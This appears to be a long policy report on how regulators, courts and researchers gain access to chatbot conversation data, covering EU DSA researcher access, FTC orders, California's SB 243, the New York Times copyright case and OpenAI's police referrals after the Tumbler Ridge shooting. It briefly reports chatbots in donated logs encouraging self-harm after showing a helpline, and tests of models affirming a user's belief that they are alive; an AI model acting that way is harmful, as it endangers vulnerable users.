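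Bekos and colleagues accepted all cookies, used only free accounts and ran every test from one location in the United States. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, addressed some of these limits by testing nine services on the web and eight of their Android apps with different cookie choices and subscriptions. Six of the websites and three of the apps disclosed conversation addresses, titles, messages or screenshots to outside companies. Some trackers switched on only after the user accepted non-essential cookies, so refusing those cookies offers some protection.

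These audits are strong evidence that the data left the browser, but they cannot show what the recipient did with it. A company that received the man's title may have deleted it or used it to show him advertisements for lawyers. Researchers also cannot see what a chatbot company passes on from its own servers, because no browser records the transfer. The findings also go out of date quickly. Before Bekos and colleagues finished their work, ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers the team had observed, and TheLawGPT fixed its leak after the researchers reported it. Other teams can repeat the tests at any time without asking the company for records.

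Researchers could record every reply to a test account for a year, but they wouldn't learn how those replies affect a person, such as whether they make someone lonelier. To study those effects, researchers need people who agree to be followed over time, as in the MIT trial, or who donate their chat histories and answer questions about their lives.

Donated chats can make test accounts more useful. Moore and colleagues suggest using the patterns they found to build simulated conversations for testing new models. A researcher could play a user who believes that the chatbot is alive, continue the conversation for hundreds of messages, and see whether the model agrees. Logs from nineteen people might then support thousands of tests without anyone reading more chats from people in distress. The simulations would cover only the kinds of harm that someone has already experienced and been willing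 to share.

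## Regulators' rules for opening chatbot data to scrutiny

Only the company's records, not donated chat histories or test accounts, could show how common a harm is among all of a chatbot's users. Outsiders have mostly seen those records on the company's terms, as with Anthropic's conversation-summary tool, but regulators can require companies to disclose data. From January 2027, a European Union law will let researchers apply for some of ChatGPT's non-public data. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has questioned companies itself, and California will require them to report a few totals.

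### The designation of ChatGPT and Reddit

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine and Reddit a very large online platform. Both companies have until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

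OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users and Reddit 57.2 million. The Commission publishes such figures without endorsing how the companies calculated them, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI's figure covers only ChatGPT's search feature, and no AI chatbot had received this designation before.

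Both companies must now assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give researchers access to data. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, notes that the companies choose their own auditors, which makes scrutiny by researchers more important.

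Some of the new duties allow scrutiny of the company without exposing its users. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe in August 2026, and it must now publish a searchable record of them. Advertisers give OpenAI "context hints" describing the conversations they want to appear beside. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that publishing these hints would reveal whether an advertiser can ask to appear next to someone describing symptoms or a personal problem, though OpenAI may dispute that it has to publish them. The public could then learn, without anyone having to read the chats, whether law firms pay to appear beside conversations about divorce.

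The threshold is based on a service's size, so it leaves out smaller companion apps, even if their users are more attached to them than most people are to ChatGPT.

### Three routes to the data

Article 40 of the DSA sets out who can obtain a designated company's data. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, the Commission and the responsible national authority can demand whatever data they need to check that the company is complying. They can use the data only for that purpose, which guards against function creep.

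The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two further routes for researchers. "Vetted researchers", approved by a national authority, can receive non-public data. A wider group, including staff of non-profit organisations, does not need vetting to obtain data that is already publicly accessible on the service. They must still be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and take only what their research on systemic risks requires.

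The public route matters most for Reddit. The MIT team that studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI could collect only top-ranked posts, and other teams relied on unofficial archives. From January, researchers who meet the conditions can demand public posts from Reddit itself. This could give them fuller samples and help them respect deletions, but it gives the people who wrote the posts no new say in who studies them.

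ChatGPT has little public content by comparison. Conversations that users shared by link might count, but it is doubtful whether an unlisted link is "publicly accessible".

### A request about suicidal thinking

Suppose a Belgian university wants to know whether ChatGPT worsens suicidal thinking. Transcripts from suicidal users would show how the chatbot answered them, but not how they would have felt without it. The company's own experiments would be more useful. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets the detailed rules for vetted access, lists the data that researchers may request, including the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. If OpenAI had tested a new model this way, the university could compare how many people in each group later showed signs of suicidal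 planning.

The team would need far larger groups than any survey or donation study could recruit. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.165%, using the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, the team would need about 1.1 million users in each group. If only a third of OpenAI's flags were correct, detecting a 10% rise in real cases would take about 9.5 million in each group.

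Even a clear difference would show only that one version did worse than another, because everyone in the test used ChatGPT. A model that made people more willing to talk about suicidal thoughts would also raise the count without making anyone more suicidal. The university therefore asks for three things: totals for each group, OpenAI's records of how it tested its classifier, and permission to read 400 flagged conversations to see how many flags are right. The request would go through these steps:

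1. **Eligibility.** The applicants show that they work for a research organisation and are independent of commercial interests. They disclose who is paying for the study and promise to publish the results free of charge.
2. **Systemic risk.** The study must help people understand a systemic risk in the EU or judge what the company is doing about it. Suicidal thinking fits easily, because the list of risks includes serious harm to mental well-being.
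3. **Choosing the data.** OpenAI must publish a catalogue of the data it holds, but researchers may ask for things that are not in it. They still have to describe records they have never seen. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* calls this problem the "data standoff". The university may not know whether OpenAI ran a suitable test at all.
4. **Necessity and proportionality.** The team explains why it needs each item and why other sources would not do. Donated logs like those that Moore and colleagues studied cannot give a rate. The totals need no text. The 400 conversations are harder to justify, and the team would have to explain why a smaller sample would be too imprecise.
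5. **Data protection.** The application states the legal ground for using personal data and assesses the risks to the people concerned.
6. **The decision.** The university applies through the Belgian authority or directly to Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. Ireland makes the final decision because OpenAI has its EU base there. The Irish authority has 80 working days to send OpenAI a formal "reasoned request" or explain why it will not, and it can extend that time if it gives reasons.
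7. **Access.** The Irish authority decides how the researchers will see the data. It could let OpenAI send them the totals but require them to read the conversations in a secure processing environment, a restricted system from which they cannot take copies.
8. **Objections.** OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not hold the data, or that access would seriously endanger the service's security or its trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the authority then has 15 days to decide.

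A company's commercial interests do not automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions. OpenAI can also ask for mediation, but the result does not bind the authority. If the university applied on 4 January 2027, everyone used all the time allowed, and there was no extension or mediation, the decision on OpenAI's objections would come in late May.

These rules would give the university more independence than Anthropic's partners had. OpenAI would not choose the researchers or have a contractual right to review their draft. Under the delegated regulation, it could not restrict the analytical software they used, and it would have to supply codebooks and records of changes to its systems. The public could see an overview of what the researchers had requested, even if the study never appeared.

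### Whether ordinary chats are covered

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Most conversations about suicide are not web searches, so the request could fail because the designation may not cover them. Bruns (2026), reporting on a lecture by the social scientist Katrin Weller in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls the designation odd and explains that the DSA has no category for very large AI services.

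In its announcement, the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that answers prompts, "including by searching the web". It also claims the power to investigate the functions behind the service and, where applicable, "any related system". The same phrase appears in Article 34, which requires companies to assess risks from their service and its related systems. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that there is a case for treating the chat function as one of these systems. The researchers' route covers the same risks as Article 34, so if chat falls within the risk assessment, the university has a good argument that it can study chat too.

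The way ChatGPT works supports this reading, because it can now start a web search without the user selecting a search mode. Suppose the man with the numb hand writes for an hour about his divorce, says he no longer wants to live, and then asks for a crisis line in his town. ChatGPT might search the web only for the last message. A researcher given only that exchange would see a quick, helpful answer, but not how the chatbot had responded to him during the previous hour.

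Past designations suggest that researchers' access may not extend to private chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, and PPC Land reports that WhatsApp's designation rests on the number of people using its public Channels feature. OpenAI could argue that a private chat resembles messaging more than search, and that its 159.1 million figure counts only search users. Olaizola Rosenblat writes that OpenAI did not contest the "hybrid" description, but the company could accept that description without agreeing that every chat is open to researchers.

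In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026), the German researcher Tobias Mast considers the classification defensible but expects its effects to depend on how the Commission applies it. The case for including chats in OpenAI's risk assessment seems stronger than the case for handing over their text. Under a narrow ruling, the university could still study how ChatGPT's search answers handle questions about suicide. That would be useful, but it would leave out most of what the university wanted to know.

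Even if chats are covered, a second dispute could arise over what counts as "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines the term. She argues that platform companies exploit this by treating data as aggregated, anonymised figures in ready-made datasets. On that view, OpenAI could offer its own labels and totals instead of conversations. The university would then have the numbers it needs for the A/B comparison but could not check them.

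### What the GDPR allows, and what users would know

The GDPR limits what data OpenAI may share, but it does not give the company a general excuse to refuse requests. Under the delegated regulation, an approved request creates a legal obligation, which is sufficient grounds for OpenAI to share the personal data specified in the request, including health data, but nothing beyond it.

The university needs its own legal ground for using the data, either a task in the public interest or a legitimate interest. Information about suicidal thoughts is health data, so the university also needs support in EU or national law to use it. The regulation does not list consent among the grounds that authorities should check, so such a study could go ahead without asking any users for their consent.

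In April 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published a draft of its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*. The guidelines tell researchers to use anonymous data where they can and pseudonymous data where they cannot. Researchers may use directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. The totals for each group in the A/B test could be truly anonymous, but the 400 conversations could not, because the stories in them may identify people even without names.

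It is less clear whether users would be told. Under the GDPR, researchers who receive personal data from a third party normally have to inform the people concerned, unless that is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research. The university would not know who the 400 people were, and identifying them to notify them would make the study more intrusive. It could publish a notice on its website, but hardly any of them would read it. OpenAI could reach them much more easily, and it has less room to rely on these exceptions because it collected the messages directly from users. A general notice in ChatGPT, shown before researchers draw their sample, would avoid telling somebody in crisis that a stranger had just read their chat.

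Users would also have little power to object. They could not stop OpenAI from complying, because the GDPR's right to object does not apply when a company shares data to meet a legal obligation. They could object to the university's use, but the EDPB says researchers may reject an objection if they need the data for a public-interest task set out in law. Under the draft, researchers could also refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair the study. But losing one conversation out of 400 would barely change the estimate, so the university would have a weak case for refusing to erase a single chat.

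These questions needed an authoritative answer before January but have not had one. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, adopted in final form on 17 September 2026, cover subjects such as advertising, recommender systems and the protection of minors, but have no section on Article 40. National authorities will have to settle them case by case, and two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same kind of chat.

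### Early experience with Article 40

The detailed rules for the vetted route entered into force on 29 October 2025, 20 months after the DSA became fully applicable in February 2024. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* had already warned of a high volume of applications and encouraged researchers elsewhere in the EU to start with their own national authority.

The first figures from Germany are discouraging. Its authority had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and PPC Land reports that six were withdrawn. These figures cover only about the first two months under the detailed rules, and some applicants may have withdrawn because they found they had asked for the wrong data or applied too early, rather than because they met resistance.

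At least one organisation has obtained vetted access. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, is using it to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above its search results, draw readers away from news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect researchers to run similar investigations of ChatGPT. AlgorithmWatch's access is an encouraging precedent for opening an AI product's data, but it is much less of a guide to the suicide study, because researchers can measure clicks to news sites without reading anyone's account of a breakdown.

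Companies have resisted even requests for public data. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency lists formal proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok, all partly over suspected failures to give researchers access to this data. AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach. It issued preliminary findings against X in July 2024 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, partly over researchers' access to public data. These cases show that the Commission will enforce the rules, but a dispute could last longer than a doctoral student's studies.

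No comparable record exists for ChatGPT, since OpenAI's duty to vetted researchers has not yet begun.

### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The United States has no equivalent of Article 40. Instead, the FTC and California have required companies to report to the government, but the amount of detail they require differs greatly.

| | Who sees the data | What the public gets | What users risk |
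|---|---|---|---|
| EU vetted access | Approved researchers, sometimes including conversation text | Free research results and an overview of each request | Strangers may read sensitive chats and recognise someone |
| FTC orders | FTC staff, who receive companies' answers and internal documents | Nothing until the FTC publishes a report or brings a case | Little if companies send policies and totals, more if they attach conversations |
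| California's SB 243 | The company sees conversations; a state office sees totals and safety procedures | A yearly count of crisis referrals | Almost nothing from the report, though the company has to look for suicidal messages |

In September 2025, the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the agency demand written answers for a study without first accusing a company of breaking the law. The orders cover harm to young users, the handling of personal information, testing before and after release, how each company makes money from users' engagement, and how it designs and approves characters.

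This approach has advantages over the European one. The FTC did not have to wait for a service to reach 45 million users, so it could include Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. It could also put the same questions to seven companies at once. A researcher could compare them under Article 40 only if all their chatbots fell within designated services. Internal documents may also reveal some kinds of misconduct better than chats do. If a safety team wrote a memo warning that a character was encouraging dependence and managers released it anyway, the memo would be better evidence of this than chat transcripts.

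But outsiders see none of this unless the FTC chooses to publish it. The law restricts its publication of trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and it has no deadline for reporting. When the agency used the same power to study social media and video streaming companies, it sent the orders in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. A study of companion chatbots that took as long would appear around June 2029, and by then the companies would probably have replaced every model it described.

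The orders therefore support accountability to a regulator more than independent scrutiny. If a company tells the FTC that few teenagers show signs of dependence, agency staff can demand the evidence. Academics can't check the classifier behind the claim, and parents won't know that the FTC asked. This secrecy partly protects users, because a government file of internal test results is much less dangerous to them than a research file of their conversations. The risk would rise if companies included real chats in their answers, and those users would probably never find out.

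### California's counts of crisis referrals

California passed SB 243 in October 2025, and its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a procedure to stop their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

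From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Under the law as passed, each report must state how many times the operator referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe its procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing the chatbot from discussing suicide with users. The report may contain nothing else, and the law expressly forbids identifiers and personal information about users. The office must post data from the reports on its website.

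The privacy protection is strong, because nobody could identify the man with the numb hand from a statement that a chatbot issued 40,000 referrals. Researchers could read it without vetting, and the company could not use users' privacy as a reason to withhold it.

A referral count is a poor measure of safety. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 conversations a year in which someone expresses suicidal thoughts. One refers the user to a crisis line in 8,000 of them and the other in 3,000. A newspaper might present the second chatbot as safer because its count is lower, although it failed to refer the user in 7,000 conversations. False alarms, in contrast, raise the count. A chatbot that showed a helpline number whenever someone mentioned a "killer headache" would have a high count even if few of those users were at risk.

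The count also doesn't include the number of users or conversations, so readers need another source to calculate a rate. One person who triggers 50 referrals in a week adds as much to the count as 50 people who trigger one each. The count doesn't show what the chatbot wrote before or after the referral, either. A service could show a helpline number, then encourage self-harm, as chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs sometimes did, and still add to its total.

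The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, which may discourage operators from using the crudest classifiers, but it does not require them to publish error rates. California could make the figures far more informative by adding the number of active users, the number of separate people referred, and the results of a regular check on a random sample of conversations. The published figures would still be totals without names, though someone would have to read the sampled chats.

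Even the current count of crisis-line referrals depends on monitoring. To identify suicidal users, the operator needs software that examines and labels users' messages, including those of the great majority who are in no danger. SB 243 does not give the state users' messages, but its reporting rules do not limit how long the company may keep the labels or what else it may use them for.

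## The court order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

Regulators have mostly asked chatbot companies for documents, totals or small amounts of text. But a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to give its opponents in a copyright lawsuit the text of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers later joined. The publishers accuse OpenAI of copying their articles to train its models and of letting ChatGPT reproduce them in its answers. Users' conversations became evidence because of the second accusation, although the users had no part in the dispute.

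Judge Sidney Stein presides over the case. Ona Wang, a magistrate judge, rules on discovery, the stage at which each side obtains evidence from the other.

### The order to keep deleted chats

When a user deleted a chat, OpenAI normally erased it within about 30 days. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop these deletions. Wang declined to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI had still not said whether it would by 13 May, when Wang (2025) ordered it to "preserve and segregate" all the chat data it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

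In a second order three days later, Wang (2025) refused to reconsider. She worried that someone using ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. If such users deleted more chats than others did, the remaining chats would understate the copying. OpenAI replied that it still held tens of billions of conversations and that the publishers were speculating. Wang did not decide whether deleted chats differed from the rest or whether keeping them all was proportionate. Stein upheld her order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

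The suspicion was worth testing, but people delete chats for many other reasons. If the man with the numb hand deleted his chat in June 2025 so that his wife would not find it, OpenAI had to keep a copy. A sample would have been enough for a test. According to OpenAI, the publishers had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations involved their works. At the higher rate, comparing 0.4 million deleted chats with as many retained ones would usually show whether such conversations were twice as common among the deleted ones. At the lower rate, the test would need 2.4 million of each. The court did order sampling, but the results are hidden in the public copy of a later filing by the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

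### Two users who tried to intervene

Two ChatGPT users asked to join the case to oppose the order. The first, Jason Bramble, applied as president of Spark Innovations. *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users* (Belanger, 2025) reports that Wang turned him down because a company needs a lawyer to file for it.

The second, Aidan Hunt, said he had sometimes given ChatGPT "highly sensitive personal and commercial information". He argued that the order created a "nationwide mass surveillance program" and raised new constitutional questions about privacy. Wang rejected his request too, and denied that her order could amount to mass surveillance.

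The judge was right in a narrow sense that the order was not mass surveillance, because the court observed no one. The order made a private company keep records it already had, and it gave nobody a new right to read them. But it also took away users' ability to delete their chats, which was the one protection they controlled. A deleted chat cannot be stolen, searched or demanded in another lawsuit, and OpenAI had to keep these chats whether or not the users had anything to do with news. In Briefly's *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users*, Corynne McSherry, legal director of the EFF, warned of "genuine risks to user privacy", both from the order itself and from the example it set for other courts.

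Wang tried to reassure users at a hearing on 27 May, saying that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). Stein later pointed out that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings. He was right about the contract, but few users would have expected that clause to mean that a lawsuit about newspapers could make OpenAI keep every chat they deleted.

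OpenAI's general duty to preserve deleted chats ended by agreement in October 2025. The company could stop preserving newly deleted chats from 26 September, but had to keep those it had already set aside, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). The agreement exempted data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and required OpenAI to continue saving the output of certain accounts. OpenAI therefore still had to keep chats that Americans had deleted over the summer. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, present the deal as a model for other firms that want to narrow a broad order.

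### How the sample grew out of a negotiation

The 20 million conversations are a different set. They date from December 2022 to November 2024 and exclude deleted chats, temporary chats and chats from business accounts, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. The set could not include the chat that the man deleted in June 2025, but it could include one he wrote in 2024 and left in his history.

In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In August they chose nearly 20 million from a list that showed details such as dates but not the conversations' text, and OpenAI began retrieving them and removing identifiers.

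The publishers expected to receive the whole sample, but OpenAI says it had offered the sample only as a pool to search for relevant chats. Wang sided with the publishers in an order that took effect on 10 November, and on 3 December she refused to reconsider.

### Relevance, proportionality and protection

Under the federal rules, a party can obtain evidence that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court weighs factors such as the importance of the evidence, the money at stake, which side has access to the information, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit.

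Wang treated all 20 million chats as relevant, including those unrelated to news. A chat that reproduces a Times article directly supports the publishers' claim. A chat about a numb hand is relevant to OpenAI's main defence, fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. That defence depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original, so it is stronger if people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to news and weaker if they use it instead of reading newspapers.

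OpenAI had publicly called reproduction of articles "a rare bug". The publishers argued that OpenAI's records were the way to check this. Test accounts could not show how often reproduction happened to real users. In a letter to the court, the News Plaintiffs (2025) rejected OpenAI's claim that more than 99.99% of the chats were irrelevant to the case. They cited OpenAI's research as suggesting that 14% to 24% of users look for information about people, current events, products and recipes, all subjects the publishers cover.

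On proportionality, Wang called users' privacy concerns "sincere" but found that three safeguards dealt with them:

- The parties had cut the sample from tens of billions of chats to 20 million.
- OpenAI was removing identifiers.
- A protective order, which restricts who can see evidence and what they can do with it, covered the material.

The first safeguard keeps most conversations private but doesn't protect the people in the sample. The second leaves people's stories intact, as it did in donated chats. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) cited two sworn statements, which the publishers had not rebutted, that its process was not designed to remove private details such as medical or financial information. The protective order is the best of the three. Under it, OpenAI could restrict the chats to lawyers, experts and others bound by strict confidentiality rules. These people could still read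 what the man with the numb hand wrote, but they have little reason to look for him and would risk punishment if they exposed him.

OpenAI relied on an appeals court's 2010 decision about thousands of wiretapped phone calls in a financial fraud case. That court held that the trial judge should have limited disclosure to relevant conversations, and that a protective order was not enough because it could not prevent the first disclosure. Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, reports that Stein distinguished the two cases because ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. The distinction is partly persuasive, since people under a wiretap do not know they are being recorded. But the users had not chosen to share their conversations with the Times's lawyers.

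Stein rejected OpenAI's objection on 5 January 2026. He could overturn Wang's decision only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law, so he did not have to decide whether full disclosure was the best balance. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that he found she had weighed privacy adequately. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) adds that he saw no requirement that a judge choose the least burdensome form of discovery. Wang had refused to pause her order, so OpenAI had delivered the chats to the publishers on 15 December, three weeks before Stein ruled. A ruling for OpenAI could not have undone any reading the publishers had done by then.

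### Targeted searches or the full sample

On 30 October 2025 OpenAI had proposed to search the 20 million chats for agreed keywords and for strings of words that also appear in the publishers' articles, then hand over only the matches. For everything else, it would supply labels from classifiers showing, for example, how many people used ChatGPT for news. At the publishers' estimated rates, the searches would produce between 200 and 1,200 conversations.

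| | OpenAI's proposal | The court's order |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the search | OpenAI, using terms that both sides agree | The publishers' lawyers and experts |
| What the publishers can read | Perhaps 200 to 1,200 matching chats, with labels for the rest | All 20 million chats, without identifiers |
| What it reveals best | Word-for-word copying | Copying, close summaries and uses nobody thought to search for |
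| Main weakness | The publishers cannot check what the searches and labels missed | Millions of people's chats are open to strangers |

The publishers had good reason to want more than the matches. If ChatGPT summarises a newspaper's investigation in its own words, the reader may never visit the newspaper's site, and a search for shared phrases could miss the conversation. OpenAI's classifiers might catch it, but OpenAI would be running them while being sued. The publishers also worried that negotiating search terms would reveal their legal strategy. OpenAI answered that both sides had already used such searches elsewhere in the case, and complained that the publishers never explained why its plan would not work.

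Both approaches required software to search all 20 million chats. They differed in who controlled the software and whether people could open chats that did not match. As a compromise, the publishers' experts could have run their own searches in a secure environment, opened the matches, and read a random sample of the rest to see what the searches missed. If 5% of conversations served as a substitute for news, 10,000 random chats would be enough to measure that share to within about half a percentage point. A rarer problem would require a larger sample, but still far fewer than 20 million chats. By comparison, a researcher seeking approved access under EU law would have to justify reading even 400 chats.

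Wang never explained why she rejected OpenAI's proposal, and Stein held that she did not have to. His ruling may be legally sound, but it left users without an explanation for a decision that affected their privacy.

### Redactions, more chats and a fight over sanctions

The delivery in December started a new dispute. OpenAI had used an AI tool to make 19 billion redactions. Wang put the number of logs at 15.4 million, so each had more than 1,200 redactions on average. At a hearing on 15 January 2026 she called the material "unusable". OpenAI described the redactions as "intentionally robust". According to MediaPost, the publishers complained that OpenAI had redacted even the web addresses of their own articles. Removing those addresses does very little to protect users and removes some of the evidence the court had ordered OpenAI to supply.

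In March Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs. They date from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI had argued that the 78 million de-identified chats among them came from the same pool as the sample and were not a new source.

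On 9 July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that the company spent two years denying that it could search its logs efficiently, although it had already searched some for their articles, and that it kept deleting chats after the preservation order. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to tell the jury that the logs contain substantial copying. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and based their request on routine discovery practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). Microsoft also opposed the request, saying it could suffer "significant spillover prejudice" (Whitford, *Microsoft joins OpenAI in opposing US sanctions motion against ChatGPT maker*, 2026).

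These are allegations, but they matter to users. In January 2025 OpenAI told the court that it had no way to save only the chats that mentioned the publishers' work. If it could have found those chats, the court might not have needed OpenAI to preserve everyone else's.

In early November 2026, both sides were still waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide issues such as fair use without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The public has so far learned little about ChatGPT from the logs, because the confidentiality that protects users also covers much of what the publishers' experts found.

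### Privacy as OpenAI's defence

The publishers called OpenAI's privacy argument "simply a pretext". National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) describes the chats OpenAI was willing to hand over as "cherry-picked". The company plainly had its own reasons to limit what its opponents could see. It also labels users' conversations for its own research without asking each user, and the publishers say that soon after the Times sued, it searched some logs to prepare its defence.

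ChatGPT users had a real interest in keeping their chats from strangers, whatever OpenAI's motives for raising it. The Times itself resisted handing over its staff's conversations with an internal tool built on OpenAI's models, and Wang refused to order it to do so. The Times invoked a legal privilege that protects reporters' work, so the comparison isn't exact, but its resistance undercuts the publishers' assurance that removing identifiers had "thoroughly addressed" users' concerns.

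OpenAI's self-interest is a good reason to check its factual claims, such as those about what its systems can search. Its privacy proposals should be judged by whether they reduce users' exposure without destroying evidence. Targeted searches did reasonably well by this standard, especially if the publishers could have checked them, but blacking out news addresses did badly.

The larger problem was that nobody represented only the users. Wang had to protect them while also settling a bitter dispute between two well-funded sides. She could have appointed an independent lawyer to argue for the users, at little cost compared with the rest of the litigation.

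### What users were told and what they could do

OpenAI announced the preservation order to users in June 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the Times had made "an inappropriate request that sets a bad precedent" and promised to fight any demand that compromised privacy. In November, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI slams court order*, the company told users that the Times wanted "20 million of your private ChatGPT conversations" to find people evading its paywall. This described the scale fairly but gave only part of the purpose, since the publishers also wanted to learn whether ordinary use of ChatGPT replaces news.

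Users could not learn from general announcements whether their own chats were in the sample. If the "tens of billions" of conversations OpenAI held numbered 40 billion and the sample were random, each conversation would have a one-in-2,000 chance of selection. Someone with 500 conversations would have about a 22% chance of having at least one in the sample.

Users also had almost no remedy. The court had refused to let the two users who tried to intervene join the case, and OpenAI said the people in the sample had no opportunity to object. The court could punish anyone who broke the protective order, but a user whose name had been removed from the conversations might never learn of the breach.

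Some users may have kept chats out of the handover by deleting them in time. The publishers say that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the conversations they had selected because it had since deleted them. Users may have requested some of those deletions. The publishers cite the missing chats as evidence of misconduct.

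## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the reporting of users to police

The lawyers who received 20 million ChatGPT conversations had little reason to identify the users, but OpenAI's safety reviewers sometimes do, because they can close a user's account or report the user to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a teenager in British Columbia over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. In February 2026 she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

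### What OpenAI knew before the shooting

OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the user's account, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning".

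Other accounts describe disagreement within OpenAI. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's government alleges the review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused. No court has tested that claim.

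On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old shooter killed two members of her family at home, six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack, according to Newsday. Once her name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which it also gave to the police. A journalist who has read many of the chats said that OpenAI would not tell him whether its systems had ever flagged the second account (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

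The ban therefore closed an account without keeping its owner off ChatGPT. O'Leary promised better detection of people who return after a ban, but this also reduces privacy, because the company has to keep some identifying information about everyone it bans and compare new users with it.

### From classifier to police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how a conversation can reach the police:

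1. Software, including classifiers and blocklists, scans what users write and how they behave.
2. A trained reviewer reads whatever the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of earlier behaviour.
3. The reviewer dismisses the case, acts on a breach of the rules or passes the case on.
4. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
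5. If OpenAI finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it notifies the police.

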